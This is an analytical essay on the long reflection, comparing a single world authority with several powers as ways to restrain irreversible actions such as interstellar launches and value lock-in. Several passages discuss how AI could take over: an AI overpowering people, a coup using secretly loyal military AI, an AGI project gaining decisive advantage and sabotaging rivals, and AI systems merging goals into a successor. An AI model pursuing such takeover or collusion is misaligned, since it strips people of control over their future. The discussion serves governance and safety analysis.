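# Single World Authority or Several Powers: What Could Hold a Civilization Back from Irreversible Action During a Long Reflection

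## What a long reflection has to prevent, and why one defector is enough

The long reflection is a proposed period in which a civilization would deliberate about what is worth doing before it takes any step that cannot be undone. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity, and the forum post *What is existential security* collects the relevant passages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or irrecoverable collapse is low and stays low. It then takes its time to work out which future it wants, and only afterwards builds that future. Other activity can continue during the reflection, but Ord asks that people be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each bold action that might fix a large part of what follows.

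William MacAskill, the philosopher who named the idea, came to it through moral uncertainty. Past societies held abominable beliefs with great confidence (Aristotle defended slavery), so the present generation is probably making equally serious errors without noticing. In a 2018 interview that MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. In another interview that year, he suggested perhaps a million years. Other estimates are shorter. The forum's encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, gives Ord's figure as "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), quoted in Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), gives "many centuries".

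Even pauses this long would lose only a small share of humanity's potential. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of that potential out of reach each year. At that rate, a pause of 1,000 years would lose one part in five million, and a pause of a million years one part in 5,000. The reflection might also be much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI systems could at some point do more of the necessary thinking in a few years than people could do in 1,000. However, the powers concerned might not accept conclusions reached that quickly.

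MacAskill has recently written more about delaying particular events than about one great pause. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists events that could force civilization onto a single trajectory and suggests ways to postpone them. Governments could stop autocrats from using artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work) to entrench themselves. They could also restrict the seizure of resources in space, perhaps by a rule that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, put expiry dates on new global institutions, and slow the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research. He warns that some of these ideas may prove harmful. In January 2026 he proposed a global convention to govern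 the intelligence explosion (Forethought, *Articles by William MacAskill*). *Why viatopia is important* describes his related idea that a constitutional convention for the world could repeatedly extend itself as its members found more questions worth settling first.

Some critics doubt that the reflection is desirable. Hanson, an economist, argued in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021) that a society kept static for centuries might come to prefer that state and never leave it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people might reason worse if they no longer suffered for their mistakes through war, commerce and growth.

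### The actions to hold back

Most lists of irreversible actions begin with interstellar launches. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes small, very fast probes that would build settlements from blueprints they carried and then copy themselves, so one burst of launches might settle most of the places anyone will ever settle. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer (defence dominance). Whoever arrived first could then stay indefinitely. Seizing resources closer to Earth could have a similar effect. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without fighting.

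Value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. MacAskill takes this definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. He also describes how a ruler could bring lock-in about by training an AGI to enforce a constitution, giving it command of the police and the army, and storing copies in many places. From time to time, someone would reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted.

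Seizure of total control often leads to lock-in, but a ruler can take control without a settled plan for the future. A leader might stage a coup using military AI systems that are secretly loyal to them, a country might use a decisive lead to take control, or an AI system might overpower people altogether. The seizure need not look permanent at the time. MacAskill calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity", where a government secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty.

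The last danger is technologies that could destroy everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, name bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology, along with weapons that nobody has yet conceived. An accident would be enough to cause such destruction. Existential security is supposed to have dealt with this danger before the reflection begins, but the safeguards must then hold throughout the reflection.

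The list could be longer. Ord's examples of potentially irreversible steps include the genetic improvement of human biology. Hanson holds that ordinary life is full of irreversible change, because many small choices add up within decades to shifts that nobody could reverse without unacceptable sacrifice. He argues that preventing all such change for centuries would take enough coordination to count as world government, and he is probably right about so wide a ban. But he also allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and Ord asks for little more than this when he prefers the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints. The narrow list is the one that several powers could conceivably share, so the rest of the argument concerns that list.

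### One authority, or several powers

The question is who could make everyone hold back. A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world government, a dominant state or an AI system could be one. A multipolar order has several powers that can each act without another's permission, and none can simply overrule the rest. A power here is any state, bloc, company or AI-run organisation that can take an irreversible action on its own.

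Several powers face a weakest-link problem, which most international cooperation does not. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this kind of problem in 1983, using the example of a low-lying island whose inhabitants each maintain the sea wall in front of their own land. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution, min(g₁, …, gₙ), however high the neighbours build. Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applies the idea to international affairs, with the eradication of disease as the standard case. Smallpox was not gone until the last country had stopped its spread.

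Restraint during a long reflection fails if even one power defects, meaning that it does what the restraint forbids while the others hold back. If four powers keep their rockets on the ground for 900 years and the fifth then launches, the restraint of the four has not prevented the launch. Many other problems tolerate a few defectors. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, so if one country in five refuses to make them, the other four countries' cuts still help. Deflecting an asteroid requires only one capable state to succeed.

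Whether one defector is enough depends on the action. One doomsday weapon or one successful seizure of the world ends the reflection for everybody. A burst of space launches by one power might claim most of what lies beyond the solar system or only part of it, depending on how fast others follow. A power that locks in values on its own territory closes off only its own share of the future, unless it later dominates the others.

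Restraint is also harder to sustain than smallpox eradication because a power may gain by defecting. Hirshleifer found that voluntary cooperation fares better in weakest-link problems than in additive ones, because no participant can rely on others to make up for its own shortfall. That result assumes that each participant wants the common good and gains nothing from spoiling it, and no country profits from harbouring smallpox. Suppose instead that universal restraint is worth R to each power, that the first to defect gets D, and that the powers left behind get L, which is less than either. If R is greater than D, a power that trusts the others has no reason to defect, but one that expects a rival to defect would rather go first than be left with L. If D is greater than R, a power will defect even when it trusts everyone. A ruler who valued a permanent claim on millions of star systems could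 put D very high. Deterrence would lower D, shared abundance would raise R, and verification would reduce the fear that a rival will defect.

### Five powers for a thousand years

Suppose five powers take part in a reflection lasting 1,000 years, and each has a 0.1% chance of defecting in any given year, independently of the others and of what came before. Over those 5,000 power-years, the chance that nobody defects is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The odds fall below even after about 139 years. For a 90% chance of getting through the full 1,000 years, each power's yearly chance of defecting would have to be about 0.002%. That is one expected defection per power every 47,000 years or so, far longer than any state has existed.

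| Yearly chance that each power defects | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | effectively 0 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.002% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

*Chance that none of five powers defects, assuming independence*

In an additive problem, the same defection rate would do less damage. After 1,000 years at 0.1% a year, about 37% of the powers would on average still be holding back, and their restraint would still help. In a weakest-link problem, it achieves nothing once one power has defected.

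The chance that no power defects depends almost entirely on the product of three numbers: how many powers there are, how many years they must hold back, and how likely each is to defect in a given year. Merging the five powers into one authority with the same 0.1% yearly rate raises the chance of success over a thousand years to only 37%, so the single authority would also have to be less likely to defect than each of the powers it replaces. If AI cut the reflection to ten years, five powers with that same rate would have a 95% chance of finishing it. *What is existential security* makes the same point about catastrophe in general, that even a very low yearly risk makes disaster practically certain in the end if it stays constant. The long-run odds are much better if the rate keeps falling. If the five powers began at 0.1% each and the rate then fell by 1% of its current value every year,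 the chance that none of them would ever defect would be about 61%.

The rates are invented, since nobody has measured them, and the assumption that the powers act independently is too simple. Powers watch one another, so a rumour that one is preparing a launch raises the rate for all of them at once, and a crisis could concentrate a century's risk in a month. Correlation can also help. If all five were tempted only in the same years, the chance of getting through would rise from 0.7% to 37%, because there would be fewer separate occasions for failure. Uncertainty about the rate raises the estimated chance of success too. If the true rate were equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%, the overall chance would be about 48%, compared with 8% for a rate midway between the two.

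The number of powers will not stay at five either. States split, new companies appear and the technology gets cheaper, so actors who could not launch in the first century may be able to in the third. The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If the other powers could detect and stop 98 of every 100 attempts, a 0.1% rate of attempts would produce a 0.002% rate of completed defections, and the powers would probably get through the millennium without one. It also assumes that the powers act independently, but every mechanism for restraint among several powers is meant to make one power's conduct depend on what the others do. The 0.7% is therefore best read as the result to expect from powers that do nothing to restrain each other.

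### Three tests

Any arrangement for restraint, whether it rests on one authority or on many, has to pass three tests.

The first requirement is coverage, which means the arrangement has to bind every actor able to take an irreversible action, including companies and AI-run organisations, and take in newcomers as they become capable. A pact among the five strongest states fails if it leaves out a private launch firm with that ability. 80,000 Hours warns that serious delay in space might demand an "infeasible amount of multilateral agreement", given the commercial and military incentives to press ahead.

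An arrangement that binds everyone when it is signed can still decay later. It also has to last as long as the reflection does, through changes of leader, new inventions and shifts in relative strength. The 0.002% figure is a rough standard for a reflection of 1,000 years, and a shorter reflection would loosen it in proportion.

The last test is revisability, meaning that the participants must be able to amend the restraint and to end it once they have finished reflecting. A ban that nobody could ever lift would itself be an irreversible action. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill acknowledges this difficulty as the "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson argues that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end, and the reflection could go on forever.

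In his Forethought essay on delay, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse unless their members reauthorise them, say every 20 years. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed only interim agreements, began to negotiate definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates make an arrangement easier to revise but harder to sustain, since each renewal gives every power an occasion to leave. With a 20-year term, an arrangement would need 49 renewals to last 1,000 years, and each would need about a 99.8% chance of success for there to be a 90% chance that all of them succeeded.

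## How a single world authority would enforce restraint, and how one could form

A world authority without rivals would not depend on 49 successful renewals, because no outside power could withdraw. How much this counts in its favour depends on what a singleton is. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes an agency that can prevent both internal and external threats and that controls such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. An authority that lost control of one space settlement during the reflection would therefore stop being a singleton, even if it still ruled everyone on Earth.

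### What counts as a single authority

Bostrom says the agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine (an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work). Such a machine might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that people would hardly notice it. A singleton could also contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

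Two of his examples have no central office. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold fundamentally the same values and so act as one agency. Or a single moral code might spread until everyone followed it. The code would direct its followers to favour one another, so if people could detect cheating, outsiders would gain by joining once enough others had. Suppose favour from every other power is worth 10, the benefit shrinks in proportion if fewer powers follow the code, and following it means giving up something worth 2. Joining is then worthwhile once more than 20% of the others have joined. If half of all cheats escape notice, following the code honestly is better than cheating only once more than 40% have joined. If following the code means giving up something worth more than 10, as it might for a ruler who badly wanted other star systems, joining is never worthwhile, even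 if all the others have joined.

Because this definition is so broad, part of the dispute over singletons is about what the word means. Ten powers could sign a treaty against interstellar launches, inspect one another, and cut off any violator so reliably that nobody ever launched. One writer could cite this world as proof that treaties work without a singleton, and another could call it a singleton, even if they agreed on every fact. Bostrom requires coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, which a treaty that covered only launches might not achieve. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons requires just that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent, and the ten powers might meet that standard, though only for launches.

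Sorting world orders into three grades avoids disputes over the word "singleton". Under *command*, one agency makes the top-level decisions and can overrule everyone else. Under a *common rule*, many agencies keep their own governments and forces, but one rule about irreversible actions binds them all, and anyone who breaks it reliably fails or loses more than they gain. Under a *balance*, independent powers hold back only while each finds it worthwhile, given what the others can do. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers every case of command and the more far-reaching common rules, but not a balance.

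An arrangement among powers is a common rule or a balance depending on whether a power can leave it. European Union law works much like a common rule among its members, but Britain left in 2020. A rule against irreversible actions would have to be harder to leave than the European Union.

### Why a balance might fail

Bostrom favors a singleton, if it is a good one, mainly because it could solve coordination problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top. Arms races are the most familiar example. They are expensive even without a war, and they can lead to war when striking first gives an advantage. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) imagines a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch. The side that struck first would have come through almost unharmed, so fear alone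 might have started a war between two governments that both wanted peace.

By the mid-1960s, both sides in the Cold War had a reasonably secure ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, but that ability depended on engineering facts that could have been different. An interstellar launch may be closer to a Cold War in which neither side had that ability, because the first to arrive may keep what it reaches.

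Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models where such a race would lead. In the model, a wave of colonists land at "oases" such as star systems, grow there, and send out "seeds" to found more colonies. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, so the first to arrive gets each one. He also assumes that colonists' values differ enough, and that they have enough autonomy, for them to try different strategies. The result does not depend on any colonist being greedy by nature.

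Suppose that one lineage waits at each star until it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in ten survives the flight, so that every colony founds 100 more. A rival lineage could leave much sooner with 20 seeds, found two colonies from each existing one, and take the next stars before the first lineage arrived. Another lineage could then overtake the rival by leaving even sooner or flying faster. This would continue until no lineage could speed up without dying out, when each colony on the frontier would found, on average, exactly one successor. In Hanson's notation, if G is the expected number of seeds that survive from one colony to the next, x the distance between generations and T the time, the frontier moves at the highest speed x/T for which G is at least 1.

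Colonists therefore put everything beyond what they need to replace themselves into speed, or into seeds that survive faster flight. If a seed faces a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, making it twice as hard halves that risk, and the number needed for one survivor falls to its square root. A million seeds of double hardness then do as well as a trillion plain ones. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building long-lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A civilization that stayed at home to deliberate would get only what the colonists left behind at the stars they passed.

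Hanson found that, if the risk in flight is constant, even lineages selected for speed do not launch until growth at home begins to slow, because a fast-growing colony gains more by waiting. He inferred that such colonists would not leave the solar system until economic growth, after its long acceleration, began to slow. The temptation to launch might therefore be weak during an intelligence explosion. It would strengthen once growth slowed, which would happen early in a society that had deliberately limited its own expansion.

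Hanson's model relies on selection over many generations of colonists, who travel in relatively short hops. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and uses limited resources, so competition inside the expanding civilization may lead to different strategies. If one burst of launches could settle most of the places within reach, selection would have little time to favor the fastest colonists. Selection for speed also doesn't necessarily eliminate good values, since settlers who cared about happiness could race first and spend their resources on happiness later. But neither point helps a civilization that wants to wait before racing, and the first launch becomes more decisive if a single burst can settle nearly everything.

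In a March 1998 mailing-list exchange, Hanson pointed out that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the colonization wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. An authority would therefore have to stop colonists before they left, while every possible launcher was still within reach. Hanson (2008) later argued that the character of the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Living things have so far coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe.

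Competition could also change the competitors during the reflection. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* warns that freely copying minds could compete until those that devoted no resources to art, leisure or perhaps even consciousness outnumbered the rest. The population at the end of the reflection might then care about little that its founders valued, even if no power had taken an irreversible step. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed, for instance by taxing runaway copying. Several powers could also prevent it if each enforced a common rule on copying at home. Defence dominance might slow the drift too, because a society that nobody can conquer does not have to match its neighbours' growth to survive.

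### What enforcement would take

Weapons and accidents are a wider problem, because the offender may be an individual. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom describes the present order as a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, with many actors pursuing their own interests and a few willing to destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly themselves. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global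 output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

A single world authority would have to restrain individuals as well as states. For individuals, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings in real time, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global output. For states, he suggests that a global institution could order the destruction of a dangerous class of weapon and send inspectors as intrusive as the task required. It might also keep an arsenal as a buffer against any state that tried to break out.

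The four dangers on the narrow list would require very different amounts of surveillance. Launching many probes at a large fraction of the speed of light would take a great deal of energy and probably large installations, so inspectors might need to watch only a few sites. A laboratory making a pathogen could look like any other laboratory. Training an AI to seize power would probably be harder to detect than the launches and easier than the pathogen, depending on how much computing it took. An authority that only had to prevent launches could leave most private life alone, but existential security during the reflection might require much closer surveillance. Bostrom suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, though he concedes that even a dormant system makes oppression more likely.

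His evidence that rival states cannot manage without such an authority comes mainly from the Cold War. The superpowers' arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986, everyone accepted that the danger was real, and disarmament would have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions. This is good evidence that a balance of power has trouble removing a danger the powers have already created, but weaker evidence about restraint. A long reflection mostly requires powers to refrain from acting, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. However, some scholars think that record owed a good deal to luck, and eight decades is short compared with 1,000 years.

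Taken together, the arguments suggest that a balance of power is unreliable wherever the first mover gains a lasting advantage, but they do not show that restraint requires command. A common rule with inspection and dependable enforcement would stop Hanson's race if it covered every launcher. Bostrom requires only institutions that settle the few disputes that could devastate civilization, even if states cooperate on nothing else. He adds that, in theory, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in a dire emergency would meet this requirement.

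### Whether one authority is likely

The singleton hypothesis holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely true than not, partly because political units have long been growing, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations. The recent part of that trend is less clearly a move towards command. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Since then, cooperation has grown among states that keep their sovereignty, which is closer to a common rule. Earlier units also often merged because they faced outside enemies, and a state about to absorb the whole world would have none left.

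Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could also help a world authority form and suppress challengers, although Bostrom notes that cryptography could work against the more centralised kinds. By 2019 he saw a faster and more robust trend towards states monitoring their own citizens than towards effective global governance. Such technology might therefore keep several rival governments in power permanently without bringing them any closer to merging.

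A single world authority could also form if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI, or in nanotechnology able to build with atomic precision, and used it to stop others from catching up. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the obvious historical test. It lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to prevent the Soviet bomb. Spies in the Manhattan Project sped up the Soviet effort, which would have succeeded within another year or two anyway. A lead has to last long enough to be useful, and its owner has to be willing to use it. A lead in AI might last long enough, since the technology could speed up its own improvement.

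Bostrom's case is somewhat stronger because a singleton, once formed, might never dissolve. But other outcomes may be just as permanent. If the yearly chance that a singleton forms and the yearly chance that settlers escape beyond anyone's reach are both 0.1%, a singleton has only an even chance of coming first. If the powers cut the risk of escape to 0.02% a year, that chance rises to about 83%. A reflection that began under a balance of powers could therefore end under a singleton because the balance had kept everyone within reach long enough for one to form.

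The political scientist Alexander Wendt makes a stronger claim in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), arguing that the world is heading for a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, individuals and groups struggle for others to recognise them as subjects in their own right. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, channels that struggle towards a world state, because no recognition is secure while states can still make war on one another. Wendt traces a path from a system of states through a society of states, a world society and collective security to a world state, which he considers the only stable end point. He accepts that particular steps may stall or reverse, and guessed that the process would take one or two centuries.

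Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable helped to bring an old idea back into academic discussion, as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) records. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) objects that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it. Constructivism, which Wendt helped to found, holds that states choose what to make of anarchy, and this is hard to reconcile with a fixed destination. Shannon adds that talk of inevitability distracts from the conditions under which a world state might become possible. Wendt could coherently answer that many paths driven by free choices can still lead to one end point. That would not establish that his end point is the right one, and an unstable order can last a very long time. A monopoly on force held jointly by many national armies would also seem to meet his definition of a world state,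 so his argument might be right and the outcome still be a common rule.

### How one could form

A single world authority could form fastest through the first project to build AGI. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe this route in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), published as work in progress. They assume that developers can align AGI, meaning they can make it follow the aims they give it. The project must then decide whose instructions come first. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which would control both the AGI and the systems the AGI goes on to build. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence and, unless others check it quickly, a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, sabotage rival projects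 and claim the resources of space. Whether to hand power back would be up to the project.

For AI to lead to a single world authority, progress must be fast, must continue long enough to produce a very large lead, and must not depend much on outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how far these conditions will hold, but that present evidence cannot rule them out. They also list less dramatic outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow progress or competitors soon catch up.

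How likely an AI project is to become a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own state starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. If a single government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold components needed to make advanced chips until they got access to the model. A consortium of governments would be the hardest to check, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer adversaries outside.

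MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively prefer that, if the first project might come to govern the world, governments run it rather than a company, several democracies share control, and its terms be explicitly temporary. They do not offer this as an overall verdict. Each country's voting weight would be fixed so that no member could gain power by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They acknowledge that fixed weights could become badly disproportionate as populations changed, a problem that a reflection lasting centuries would make worse.

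Countries outside the project would need large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Trying to create an authority that could enforce restraint might therefore start a war that restraint was meant to prevent.

The forum version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) supports shared control with a rough calculation. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four would have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. That figure assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, and it covers a single moment. If all four offices changed hands every five years, the chance that four would-be autocrats held office together at least once in 1,000 years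 would be about 27%. In a comment on the post, Ebenezer Dukakis argued that political factions often span borders, so several democracies might fail together, and recommended designs that survive many failures at once.

A slower route is for states to consent to a world authority after a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could build support for something stronger. But these precedents are weak. The League did not prevent the Second World War, and the UN Charter gave five powers a veto over enforcement, so the strongest states could block action against themselves. Many Manhattan Project scientists wanted international control of atomic energy after 1945 but had little influence on policy.

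Timing makes this route even harder. Bostrom points out that one reluctant state can delay an agreement for decades, by which time another that had agreed may have changed its mind, and that a new technology might leave only a short time between the first clear warning and disaster. The disaster would also have to be bad enough to persuade every power but still leave their governments able to act.

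AI systems might also merge. Two of them, each acting for a different state or company, could conclude that fighting or endlessly watching each other would be worse than compromising. They could then build a single successor to pursue a weighted mixture of their goals, and transfer their resources to it. Each side would need a way to check that the successor would keep to the bargain, a problem shared by any treaty that AI systems carry out.

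A merger of goals, or the convergence of values that Bostrom counts as a singleton, could also lock in values during a long reflection. Convergence through open argument might mean that the reflection had succeeded, but convergence through competition, persuasion by superhuman AI or a bargain between machines would fix values before people had decided which to adopt. A merged system could avoid this only if its goals left that decision open, for instance by preventing launches while people deliberated and then accepting whatever they decided.

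## How a single authority can fail

An authority that nobody can overrule will accept the conclusions of a long reflection only if its leaders want to, or if people inside it can make them. A bad national government also faces pressure from outside. Bostrom points out that a country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, other states may intervene or invade, some of its people may emigrate, and more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution. A bad single world authority would face none of these pressures, so the whole civilization would go bad with it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating.

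Pressure from inside may weaken too. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news because a warning sounds like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictatorship in which repression makes the ruler safer for now but makes losing power later more dangerous, so the ruler picks loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. A long reflection run this way would go badly even if nobody took an irreversible step such as launching a probe.

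Bostrom replies that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it. Suppose it contained 200 self-governing regions. People could leave a badly run region or copy a better one, but every region would still answer to the same central authority. The regions could correct that authority only if some of them had enough force, money or legal power to defy it, and an authority that allowed this might no longer meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

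A narrow remit might limit the damage more directly. The authority could police a few irreversible actions and leave everything else to its members. Caplan doubts that narrow remits stay narrow. He argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental policy affects so much of the economy. An authority that policed only interstellar launches would have few sites to watch and probably less reason to expand, but one that also policed engineered pathogens could claim a reason to inspect almost any laboratory.

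### Why a bad authority might never end

Caplan thinks the great totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century fell quickly mostly because they were unlucky, rather than because such regimes are unstable. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Communist rule was most secure while it was starving millions of people, and it softened under successors who were unwilling to keep doing so. He thinks they changed course mainly because senior officials could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut itself off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind and become easy to conquer.

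A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to envy, and it could stagnate without losing to anyone. Caplan concedes that history offers few cases, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one. Still, a long reflection under one authority would deliberately create several of his conditions, including a lack of rivals and restrained growth.

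Even a benevolent authority would have to solve succession. If its leaders served for 20 years each, a reflection of 1,000 years would involve 49 handovers, as many as the renewals a 20-year treaty would need, and each new leader would have to want restraint. The tools that could guarantee this are the ones Caplan fears: brain scans that expose sceptics inside the ruling party, genetic selection for docility, and life extension, which would let one leader stay indefinitely. (He thinks mass surveillance matters less, because ordinary dissidents were never the main threat to totalitarian regimes.) Any of these tools could keep out a leader who wanted to launch early, but also one who had correctly concluded that the reflection was over.

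With AGI, institutions could stay stable for much longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI-based institutions could competently pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die, their successors read the founding documents differently, and records decay. An AGI enforcing a digitally stored constitution could avoid all three problems.

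Redundancy can greatly reduce the risk that a single authority's goals become corrupted. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and restores all nine every year to the version that most of them share. An error would survive only if five or more copies failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original would be in all nine, and comparing them would not reveal it.

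An institution built this way would treat every departure from the original as damage. If people discovered in year 600 that the founders had been wrong about something important, the yearly restoration would undo their correction. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's definition, under which the stable values of an AGI singleton are locked in whatever they are. The founders could try to avoid this by specifying a decision procedure and leaving the values open, but someone would still have to specify who may take part. If an AGI had enforced the electorates of 1800, hardly any women could vote today.

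One answer is to give the authority a mandate that expires. MacAskill and Hadshar favour this because they think people will design a much better world government after more thought, with help from AGI. Expiry worked for Intelsat, but its members were sovereign states that could have left, whereas the subjects of a world authority could not. The founders could perhaps design the AI systems enforcing its rules to stop taking orders on a fixed date unless a new vote renewed the mandate. That would work only if the authority could not retrain the systems first, and it would leave the ban on irreversible actions unenforced if the vote failed.

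Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gives complete unification at most a 20% chance, since a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 5%. He says the numbers are guesses, but the last two differ by a factor of 250, so the risk would still be much higher with one country even if both estimates were quite wrong. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more sceptical, since a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. But creating a world authority, even for good reasons, would complete the first step.

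Having several powers offers little protection if all of them are closed tyrannies. Caplan notes that a few totalitarian states, like the three in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could be nearly as stable as one, because no official in any of them would see a better way of life abroad. In a comment on Caplan's 2005 Econlib post, Herb Kahler countered that a world despot would lack the foreign enemy that tyrants use to justify emergency powers. He is right that despots find foreign enemies useful, but they have often used internal ones instead.

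### Rivals inside the authority

Merging several powers into one authority does not remove the people who wanted to take irreversible action. Provinces, armed services, companies and the AI systems that run the inspections would still have their own interests, and any of them might try to capture the centre or break away from it. The Soviet Union split into fifteen states in 1991, and four of them had nuclear weapons on their soil. All but Russia gave theirs up within five years, under heavy diplomatic pressure and with promises from other countries. A world authority that broke up like this could leave several new powers with launch sites, no treaty between them and no outsider to mediate.

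Shared control is the usual protection against capture. MacAskill and Hadshar calculate that if each of four leaders has a 20% chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that all four want it is 0.16%. The risk of capture is that low only if the leaders' wishes are independent and all four would have to conspire. If any two could seize the project, perhaps because one controlled the data centres and another the army guarding them, the chance that at least two wanted to would be about 18%.

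The other assumption is that the four leaders' intentions are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of an authoritarian wave sweeping all four countries. Each leader has a 65% chance of wanting autocracy during a wave and a 15% chance otherwise. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all four want it rises to about 1.8%, more than eleven times the original figure. If all four offices changed hands every five years, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 years would rise from 27% to more than 97%. Going from four leaders to eight cuts the risk 625-fold if their intentions are independent, but less than sixfold if waves are possible.

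Democracies share economic shocks, media and political trends, so the second model seems closer to the truth, although its numbers are invented. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a 24-country survey in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31%. The lower figure supports their preference for a coalition of democracies over a global democracy, but it is still a large minority. If all the leaders took advice from the same AGI, a hidden flaw in it could also sway them all at once.

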